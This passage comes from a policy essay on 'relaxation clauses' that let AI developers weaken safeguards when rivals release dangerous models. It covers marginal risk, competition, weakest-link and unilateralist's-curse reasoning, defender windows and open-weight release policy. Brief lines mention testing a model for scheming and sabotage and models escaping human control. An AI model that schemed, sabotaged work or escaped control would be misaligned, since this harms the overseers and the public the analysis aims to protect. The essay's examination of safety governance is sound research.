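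The total risk has risen from one successful attack a year to five, and dropping the safeguards would raise it to six. OpenAI's clause permits an adjustment only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. A 20% rise in successful attacks of this kind seems unlikely to pass that test, even though the safeguards have lost most of their value.

In practice, nobody knows these rates. A trial would need roughly 86,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.5% and 0.6% at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers can use easier tasks that more people complete, but they must then infer what the results mean for a real attack. In its February announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) said that even an extensive laboratory trial had left the biological risk of its models ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time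 such studies finish.

### The danger of stopping alone

The second argument for relaxing is about competition, and it matters most when a safeguard would require a company to stop work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic retreated from this in version 3, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

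Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that he saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers similarly fear that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in AI.

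The argument is strongest for protections that no company could build quickly. Anthropic expected its old policy to eventually require it to protect its weights from the most capable states. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, that called the highest level of such security "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to pause, potentially for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

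A pause might still help if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a company can lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone that they are dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its biology safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that others would see a pause then as crying wolf, though he accepts that pausing alone could someday be the best option.

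All of this assumes that the careful company does more good by staying in the race than harm by speeding it up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes that case from experience. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. He believes that a leading company has more influence of this kind, but admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that companies not in the lead have some of this influence too. A company that fell behind would therefore lose some of its influence, but probably not all of it.

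The length of the pause also matters. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, while a two-year pause would exceed it. Fear of falling behind is therefore a good reason not to promise an open-ended halt, but a much weaker reason to refuse any delay.

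Anthropic's leaders also distinguish between steps a company can take alone and steps it can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, whatever its competitors did, but thought that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination between companies and eventually between governments. In June 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Karnofsky is less hopeful and doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. If he is right, a promise to stop when everyone else stops may never take effect.

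### Putting the exception in writing

Some supporters also argue that relaxation clauses make companies more honest. If a company would not stop while its rivals carried on, they say, it should admit this in advance so that governments and the public do not rely on a promise it would break. The idea dates back to the start of safety frameworks, which Karnofsky helped METR develop in 2023. METR's first proposal allowed a company to continue if it considered the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had tried every other way of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

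In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published with the research organisation GovAI in 2026, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare three choices that Anthropic faced. It could have kept its pledge, actually paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception in its footnote when the time came. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They prefer the third choice because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice.

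Their reasoning does not fully support a clause like OpenAI's. They object to keeping the pledge and using the exception because Anthropic would then have an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even if this was false. OpenAI has much the same incentive, since it can adjust its safeguards only after judging that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise. With a written exception, the public knows that the company may relax its safeguards, which is useful, but the company's later judgment is no more reliable.

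Strict promises can distort judgment too. If a company must stop once its model crosses a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's risk assessment came under this kind of "distortive pressure" as the more demanding requirements approached. An exception relieves the pressure, because staff can report a danger without forcing the company to stop. But Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. Demanding commitments seem to have worked when the company could meet them, so the case for exceptions is stronger for protections a company can't achieve than for those it already has.

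### Loosening, training and publishing

People can use these arguments to defend loosening the safeguards on a model already in service, continuing to train more capable models, or publishing a model's weights. A company could have good grounds for one of these decisions but not the others.

The case for loosening safeguards depends on marginal risk. The outside model must give attackers nearly the same help with the same kind of harm, and the safeguards' drawbacks must outweigh the harm they still prevent. A company can filter biology questions and still train models and do safety research, so competition adds little to this case unless the safeguards drive away so many customers that the company can no longer keep up. Anthropic makes the competitive argument most fully but does not use it to weaken its existing safeguards. It found that it could sustain its biology protections without anyone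 else's cooperation, and it plans to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do.

The case for continuing to train depends on the competitive argument, and a rival's progress would be enough to support it, even without a release. The company has to believe that others will carry on regardless, that it would lose much of its influence by pausing, and that keeping this influence outweighs the harm of speeding up the race. Even if all this is true, the new model may need stronger safeguards. Suppose that in the earlier example, the company's next model without safeguards would let 1.5% of attackers succeed, while the open model stayed at 0.5%. Safeguards on the new model would prevent ten successes a year, twice as many as the company's safeguards prevented before the open release.

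The company would need the strongest evidence before publishing weights, because it could not restore its safeguards if it had misjudged the risk. It would have to show that its model gives attackers almost nothing beyond what existing open models offer, even after users remove its refusals and train it further. In the example, publication would allow one more successful attack a year.

The company could also point to the benefits of openness, which Kapoor and colleagues list as innovation, competition, scientific research and giving more people a say in how models behave. But NTIA compared marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, and an existing open model capable enough to make the new model's marginal risks small may already provide most of the same benefits. The company would need to offer legitimate users something that existing open models lack, without offering attackers a similar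 improvement.

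## The case against letting the least careful developer decide

Critics evaluate the clause when a company is deciding whether to adopt it, whereas the arguments for relaxing safeguards assume that a dangerous model is already available. Critics object that the clause ties the company's safeguards to whichever developer cares least about them. That developer can trigger the clause by releasing a dangerous model without protections, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone or even think about its rivals' policies. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do this.

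### How likely the trigger is

Suppose each of *N* outside developers has the same chance *p* of making such a release in a given year and decides independently. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one release is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Yearly chance for each developer | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
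|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

A developer with a 5% yearly chance of such a release would go 20 years on average before making one. With ten such developers, the chance of at least one release is 40% within a year and 92% within five years. To keep the group's yearly chance at 5%, each developer would have to lower its own to about 0.5%.

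These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured *p*. *N* is uncertain too, because it includes only developers able to build a model that crosses the threshold. But several developers' models have scored similarly on at least one relevant test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an August 2025 comparison of models on the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in biological risks. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. *N* may also grow. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes DeepSeek's efficient training as proof that huge budgets do not keep newcomers out.

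The formula gives the chance that a company would be allowed to relax its safeguards, which is higher than the chance that it would do so. OpenAI's clause says only that the company "could adjust" them. If OpenAI used the clause after one in four such releases, the 40% would fall to about 10%. OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes accept delays. In August 2026, it said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, and it did not make either step conditional on what its rivals did. However, it was responding to dangers from its own models, so this is weaker evidence of what it would do if a free model were taking its customers.

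Who holds the permission also matters. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they bind, from allowing an action to demanding it. They concluded that the framework allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy more dangerous capabilities, "especially if other AI developers do so". They also point out that the company's leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. Another developer's release can therefore remove an obstacle for an executive under commercial pressure to go ahead, although the decision remains OpenAI's.

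### Promises that need everyone

The odds are worse for a promise that holds only if every developer complies. If eight developers are each 90% likely to comply, the chance that all eight do is only 43% (0.9^8). With 12 developers, the number METR found to have published frameworks, the chance falls to 28%. For a 90% chance that all 12 comply, each would have to be about 99% likely to comply.

Anthropic has promised to match its competitors if all of them are careful, so the promise would not apply if even one were careless. If Anthropic had three competitors with highly capable models, and each independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all three would meet it is about 73%.

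An unconditional promise might not survive either, because the industry fears falling behind, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also describes. But a company could make its promise tolerate a few defectors. A promise that held as long as at least six of the eight developers complied would survive 96% of the time. Two defectors might still ruin the company's competitive position if they were the two strongest. In most cases, though, the company could keep its promise without letting any single developer cancel it.

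### When developers influence one another

All of these figures are based on the assumption that developers' decisions are statistically independent. This is unlikely, since developers read the same research, compete for the same customers and face some of the same laws. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of a dangerous release each year, the yearly chance of at least one could be anywhere from 5%, if they always act together, to 50%, if no two ever release in the same year. For the eight developers who are each 90% likely to comply, the chance that all do so could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

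Shared influences usually move the result towards the safer end of these ranges. Suppose each developer's chance of a release is 1% in half of all years, when developers are cautious, and 9% in the other half, when they are reckless. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one release among ten developers falls from 40% to 35%, because releases bunch together in the years when developers are reckless. Treating developers as independent therefore overstates how often a first release happens, though only slightly in this case.

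Imitation of an earlier release cannot change the chance of the first release, but it makes a second and third more likely. A relaxation clause can spread this effect to careful companies, since it gives them a formal reason to weaken their own protections after the first release. Fear of being second could also make a first release more likely, if a developer publishes early because it expects a rival to do so.

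Regulation helps most when it covers every developer. If a law cut each of the ten developers' chance of making a dangerous release from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one such release would fall from 40% to 10%. If the law covered only six of them, the chance would fall to 23%. Even if those six never made a dangerous release, the chance would still be 19% because of the other four. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among leading labs, together with government measures that change their incentives and encourage international collaboration. Without international collaboration, the rules would not cover many non-signatory developers.

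*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds a large difference between a common rule and separate efforts. In its model, the risk is 75.0% when labs race and 4.1% when they coordinate. Requiring every lab to devote a 25% share to safety while they continue to race reduces the risk only to 53.6%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a careful company's own safeguards cannot make up for the lack of a common rule. Defenders of relaxation clauses could agree with this but would still disagree with critics about whether the company should keep its safeguards.

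### The lowest stretch of the wall

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes a weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. If several landowners each maintain one stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, so the owner who builds the least determines how well everyone is protected. The paper compares this with the usual summation rule, under which contributions add up, and a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts.

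His result is more hopeful than the critics' argument. People tend to provide too little of a shared good when they can rely on others to provide it. This problem is worst under the best-shot rule, and considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation. Under the weakest-link rule, a landowner who builds too low cannot rely on the neighbours' higher walls, so has a strong reason to contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the predicted pattern in experiments where participants moved in turn.

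Later work is less encouraging. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* considers contributors who know their own costs but not one another's. Several outcomes can then be stable, and even the best of them is inefficient. AI developers are in a similar position because they seldom know what a safeguard costs a rival or how seriously the rival takes it.

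The hopeful result also requires that the contributors want the wall. Suppose two landowners would build to three metres, while a third, whose house stands on a hill, builds to one. The extra two metres protect nobody, so the first two might sensibly stop at one metre as well. A relaxation clause uses much the same reasoning. Stopping at one metre saves the careful owners some wasted effort, but it also lets the owner who cares least about flooding set the height of the whole wall.

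Protection against misuse only partly follows the weakest-link rule. It would follow the rule exactly if every attacker could find and run the least guarded model and do as much harm with it as with any other. In the earlier example with 1,000 attackers, the company's safeguards still prevented one successful attack per year after the open release. The critics' argument is stronger when models differ widely in how easy they are to find and run and in how much harm they enable, because a company that copies the least careful developer then gives up real protection.

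### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can make a dangerous release without being careless or malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an action that affects the others, such as publishing a hazardous discovery. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to act.

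Their formula for the chance of at least one mistake is the same 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is now the chance that one person wrongly judges the action to be good. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, one person gets it wrong 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person gets it wrong rises to about half with four people and 82% with ten. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to frontier AI companies and argues that they would face this problem even if they were purely altruistic.

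The curse also applies when one member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only when every signatory ratifies them, and the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him. A single giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. A safety promise that depends on full compliance can fail in the same way.

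AI development does not match the model closely. Developers want money and prestige as well as the common good, and their errors are not independent when they rely on the same tests. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but a release by a weak developer may do little harm. Most importantly, one person's action settles the matter in their model, while under a relaxation clause a second company still has to decide whether to respond.

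That second decision can suffer from the curse too. If several companies have relaxation clauses, each must judge whether weaker safeguards would increase the overall risk. The most optimistic company will probably relax first, and it is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who cannot confer should each consider what it would mean if their own estimate were the highest, and demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of their examples, the estimate should exceed zero by 0.54 standard deviations when two people could act, and by one standard deviation when four could. A company considering relaxing its safeguards could similarly ask why others with much the same evidence had kept theirs.

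Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against their advice. A supporter of open weights might likewise see a developer that publishes its model as a useful dissenter, but this would at most justify publishing the model. If society benefits from having one capable open model, that release has already provided the benefit, and another company does not need to weaken its safeguards to provide it.

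### Why a non-signatory is not like a rival that has promised

When two developers promise each other restraint, each can respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In an illustrative case, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it races while the other pauses. A cheater gains only until the other country finds out and restarts, after which both get 1.0. The threat of restarting deters cheating only if the other country would carry it out, which requires its strategic gain from restarting to outweigh the extra cost and the greater risk of catastrophe.

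The threat of a relaxation clause gives a developer that has promised nothing little reason to change its behaviour. If OpenAI loosens a biology filter, the other developer keeps its model and its users, and OpenAI had offered it nothing in return for restraint that it could now withdraw. OpenAI is also allowed to relax safeguards only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, so the change should do little harm to the other developer's staff, even as members of the public.

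A non-signatory might still fear a pandemic or a public backlash as much as anyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster, which gives each a reason to care how fast the other goes. But the clause itself adds very little to a non-signatory's fear of disaster.

Some non-signatories might even welcome looser safeguards elsewhere. A developer criticised for its lack of protections would look less unusual, and it might find its rivals' models easier to study and copy if they relaxed their access limits. But others could lose customers. Some customers choose open-weight models because the guarded ones refuse too many legitimate requests, as Hugging Face found, and they might return to the guarded models if the refusals stopped. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues similarly, in defence of OpenAI's clause, that a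 company gains less from acting recklessly if its competitors can follow. This deterrent seems strongest for a company that sells access to its model, and weaker for a developer that mainly wants people to adopt its free one.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate a related problem of fairness with four nations that agree to decide by majority vote whether anyone should carry out a project that would alter the climate. A fifth nation wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others when it will not accept the same limits, and that excluding it might encourage nations to accept the vote. A clause that any developer's conduct can trigger gives a non-signatory this kind of influence. Excluding non-signatories from the clause would remove that influence but would not make their models any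 less dangerous.

A relaxation justified by an open-weight release also has no natural end, because nobody can recall the released model. That model should matter less as OpenAI builds more capable ones, because it becomes a poorer substitute for them. But the clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", and a single level such as High can cover models of quite different strength. An expiry date would force OpenAI to repeat its assessment, which Section 4.3 does not require when a stronger model reaches the same level.

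### What critics said about OpenAI's clause

Some of the criticism in April 2025 was about the whole industry's direction. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and accused companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable AI systems while admitting the massive risks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) printed his statement beside the clause, but Tegmark did not discuss the clause's conditions. In the same article, the AI critic Gary Marcus addressed the clause more directly. He took it as a sign that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone" and said that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions.

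The article quotes OpenAI's statement that it may adjust its requirements, but leaves out the conditions that follow in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Those conditions make the clause less alarming than Marcus's remark implies, but they do not fully resolve his concern because OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing safety evaluations of powerful models. OpenAI, for instance, had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model frontier. Section 4.3 depends on the same word, since it applies to the conduct of another "frontier" developer. A company could be tempted to define the term narrowly to avoid duties such as publishing safety evaluations, then broaden the definition when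 it wants to use the exception in Section 4.3.

Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He accepted that other developers' actions can make a once-dangerous step harmless, and he liked the requirement to announce any adjustment because it would expose the other company's irresponsibility. He also wanted OpenAI to name that company and explain exactly what it had done. He worried most that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse when it did not apply, especially if the competitor was well behind. He thought OpenAI would probably be wise to keep its precautions for its own sake, however recklessly Meta, xAI or DeepSeek behaved.

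Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the section on marginal risk "good", although he considered the framework overall totally inadequate. He did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than the other developer, but he thought it better for the company to promise a public announcement and supporting evidence than to promise neither. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, if they ever were. He did not think the framework was strong enough to constrain OpenAI much anyway.

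Stein-Perlman also found it unclear whether OpenAI's High threshold for biology means that a model enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. The same uncertainty affects the trigger, because OpenAI has to decide whether another developer's model is High. He complained that the requirement for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk is almost meaningless. If outsiders cannot tell how much protection OpenAI originally required, they will find it hard to judge how much it has given up.

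### Whether "more protective" sets a minimum

OpenAI answers the fear of a race to the bottom by promising to stay more protective than the other developer. This promise somewhat limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards when the other developer hosts its model and guards it reasonably well. If a rival's safeguards stop 80% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could relax its own only to just above 80%. But if the rival's model can be downloaded and has no safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise with safeguards that stop only 1% of attackers.

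The promise also compares models' safeguards but ignores their abilities. In the earlier example, 0.5% of the 1,000 yearly attackers succeed with the open model, and 1.5% would succeed with the company's next model if it had no safeguards. Attackers the company blocks use the open model instead.

| Attackers the company's safeguards stop | Successful attacks a year | More protective than the download? |
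|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.5 | Yes |
| 50% | 10 | Yes |
| 5% | 14.5 | Yes |

The company could therefore keep its promise while successful attacks rose from 5.5 to 14.5 a year. Only OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk could prevent this.

Mowshowitz proposed a stricter comparison. OpenAI's model would have to be no more capable than the other developer's and have all of its protections and more, and a trusted third party would have to confirm both. If the other model is a download with no safeguards, almost any protections would meet the second condition, so only the limit on capability would restrict much. That limit would prevent the company in the example from relaxing safeguards on its next model, which is three times as useful to attackers as the download.

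A minimum that didn't depend on what other developers did would be more meaningful still. A company could require that its safeguards always withstand a set amount of effort by skilled testers. Anthropic's biology plan is closer to this approach, because it has no exception for a competitor's release. Defenders of relaxation clauses point out that a fixed minimum would sometimes preserve a safeguard that had become nearly useless. For harms that could kill thousands of people, most critics would probably accept that drawback, because a company that keeps a useless filter for too long can still remove it later.

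## The case for relaxing only when defences are ready

A third view is that a company should loosen safeguards like this filter as defences against misuse improve, whatever its rivals have released. Safeguards on the most capable models delay attackers' use of a new ability, and defenders can use that time to fix software or stock medicines. The researchers who developed this idea were writing about public policy rather than relaxation clauses, so applying it to the clauses takes some inference.

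### How a capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the delay. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls as chips get cheaper and training methods become more efficient. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to be first to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones, and other developers follow as those abilities get cheaper.

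Suppose, with invented figures, that a new hacking ability costs $1 billion to train and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A developer with a budget of *B* dollars can afford it after log(1 billion / *B*) / log 3 years. That is 2.1 years for a company with $100 million and 10.5 years for a hobbyist with $10,000. If the company immediately publishes its weights, the hobbyist gets the ability more than eight years earlier.

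During the gap, the leader can use its better model for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's protective measures depend on how long the gap lasts. They also note that a developer may fail to notice a dangerous ability until the public already has it, which would waste part of the gap.

### Adaptation buffers

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and argues for using that time to prepare defences. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Regulators can keep track of the few developers at the frontier, but a fixed capability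 keeps getting cheaper to build, so restricting it would require ever more invasive controls that work less and less well.

She proposes treating the gap as an "adaptation buffer" that begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Companies can lengthen the buffer by using uplift trials and other tests to detect the danger sooner, or by keeping frontier models private for months or years to delay the capability's spread. She supports delaying the spread but opposes trying to prevent it forever.

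Much of the defensive work she suggests needs no AI. For cyberattacks, it includes training critical infrastructure operators and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also presents adaptation as a crucial complement to restrictions on what AI systems can do.

Toner admits that a buffer could be too short, or the adaptations too hard, to prevent catastrophic attacks. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. The third view therefore gives a company no reason to relax protections against a model's own unauthorised actions, however good outside defences become.

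### A cyber timeline

Events in 2026 show how a buffer can work for cyber capability. In April, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. On April 7 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to the model so that they could repair their software first. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, says that in 2026 the company also began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still doing so in November, when it limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers.

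Patching went much more slowly than discovery. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public figures for May 22, which list 1,596 flaws disclosed to open-source projects and 97 patched. In September the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed and 2,096 more that Anthropic had reported but not confirmed as fixed. By November the number fixed was 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), while Anthropic's list of findings had grown to 37,966.

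Most of the September findings had not yet reached the software's maintainers, so dividing 217 by 37,966 would exaggerate the failure. Of the findings that had reached them, excluding those Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, about 9% were fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

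The last step is for open-weight models to catch up. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put their lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months. A lag of that length, counted from April 7, would bring an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November, although AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would make as large a jump.

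#### If the gap is shorter than patching takes

Anthropic follows the software industry's custom of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. Suppose a maintainer takes 60 days to write a patch and users take the full 45 days to install it. The flaw then stays open for 105 days after its discovery. With a gap of seven months (about 210 days), defenders can close every flaw they find in the first 105 days. With a gap of four months, they can close only the flaws they find in the first 15 days, and with three months they can't close any.

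Attackers with the free model can then search the same code for flaws that defenders have found but not repaired. Finding more flaws or allowing more time helps only if maintainers make the repairs. Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and early November, so another two months at that pace would have added little protection to the open-source projects on its list.

A company with money and staff can move faster. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people searched the company's systems and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. But later checks found that some patches had been added to the code but had not yet reached all the machines that needed them.

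A new buffer may also start before defenders have used the previous one. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, have since broken into a better-protected network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

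### Thinking Machines Lab's policy

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer of open-weight models, has made society's defences part of its release policy. It published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on July 31, 2026, shortly after releasing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company bases the decision to publish weights on two questions.

The first is whether the model is safe. The company tests which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It also wants to know whether filtering the training data or further training can remove dangerous specialist knowledge while leaving general ability intact, which it calls an active research question rather than an established solution.

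The second question is whether "the ecosystem" is ready, meaning the people and organisations that would have to cope with the model's misuse. The company looks for several layers of defence. Organisations should be able to patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers should be developing tools that use AI to strengthen defences at scale.

Defenders need capable models to build these protections, but wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse the models. Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing models in stages. It could first offer monitored access through its own service, let customers adapt the model on its machines, or admit only defenders it has vetted. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The stages must also move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. A model that the company holds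 back today could become safe enough to publish later because the outside world has changed.

#### How the company assessed Inkling

Neither Inkling model was at the frontier, so the company mainly considered whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It regarded this test as important but insufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its accessibility, or the ease of customising it could make harmful abilities easier to use.

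The assessment had three parts:

- Internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, as well as general misuse, including by models using tools. A further set paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Both models performed in line with other open-weight models.
- Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on the model's behaviour, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.
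- A fine-tuning study trained the models further to find out how dangerous they could become in the worst case.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed.

This testing goes well beyond comparing benchmark scores, but the decision still rested mainly on a moving baseline, so the main test, like DeepSeek's lowest tier, would become easier to pass whenever another developer published a more dangerous model. The question about society's defences seems to have mattered little for Inkling. It will matter most when the company has a model that can do things existing open-weight models can't.

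### OpenAI's temporary advantage

OpenAI has adopted a similar idea for cybersecurity. In its April 2026 action plan, it called it almost certain that advanced cyber-capable AI would become available worldwide, and wanted democratic societies to turn their temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage. In its October blueprint, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage.

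OpenAI wants governments to use the window to require developers, model hosting services, businesses that build on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants stronger public institutions, and it wants defenders to have advanced AI. Some of the weaknesses it lists, such as insecure software, poor access controls and underfunded maintenance, are decades old.

The blueprint fits awkwardly with OpenAI's relaxation clause, which sets no separate condition that defenders be ready. OpenAI could consider defences when it judges the overall risk, but if another developer released a model before most systems were patched, the defenders' window would end and OpenAI could weaken its safeguards on the same day.

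### Who decides that defences are ready

Thinking Machines Lab decides for itself when defences are ready, so it has the same conflict of interest as the companies with relaxation clauses. Outsiders have trouble checking even the work that companies publish. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. VulnCheck questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, and notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

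Supporters of the third view can answer that outside testers and stronger public institutions could take over some of this judgment. AISI already measures the gap between open and closed models. A public body could also measure how long serious flaws stay unfixed on machines in use, and compare that time with the gap. If repairs usually took longer than the gap, it would be unreasonable to call the defences ready.

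Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, objects that restrictions slow defenders, who outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. He argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models that monitor and block them when open models are only a few months behind. He would make frontier cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming attackers' operations.

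This is a strong objection to blanket refusals, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. Giving vetted defenders access partly answers it, though a small open-source project may struggle to get approval. Saxe's case is weaker when the closed model can do things that no free one can, because attackers would then have more reason to use it despite the risk of detection.

### Biology has no software patch

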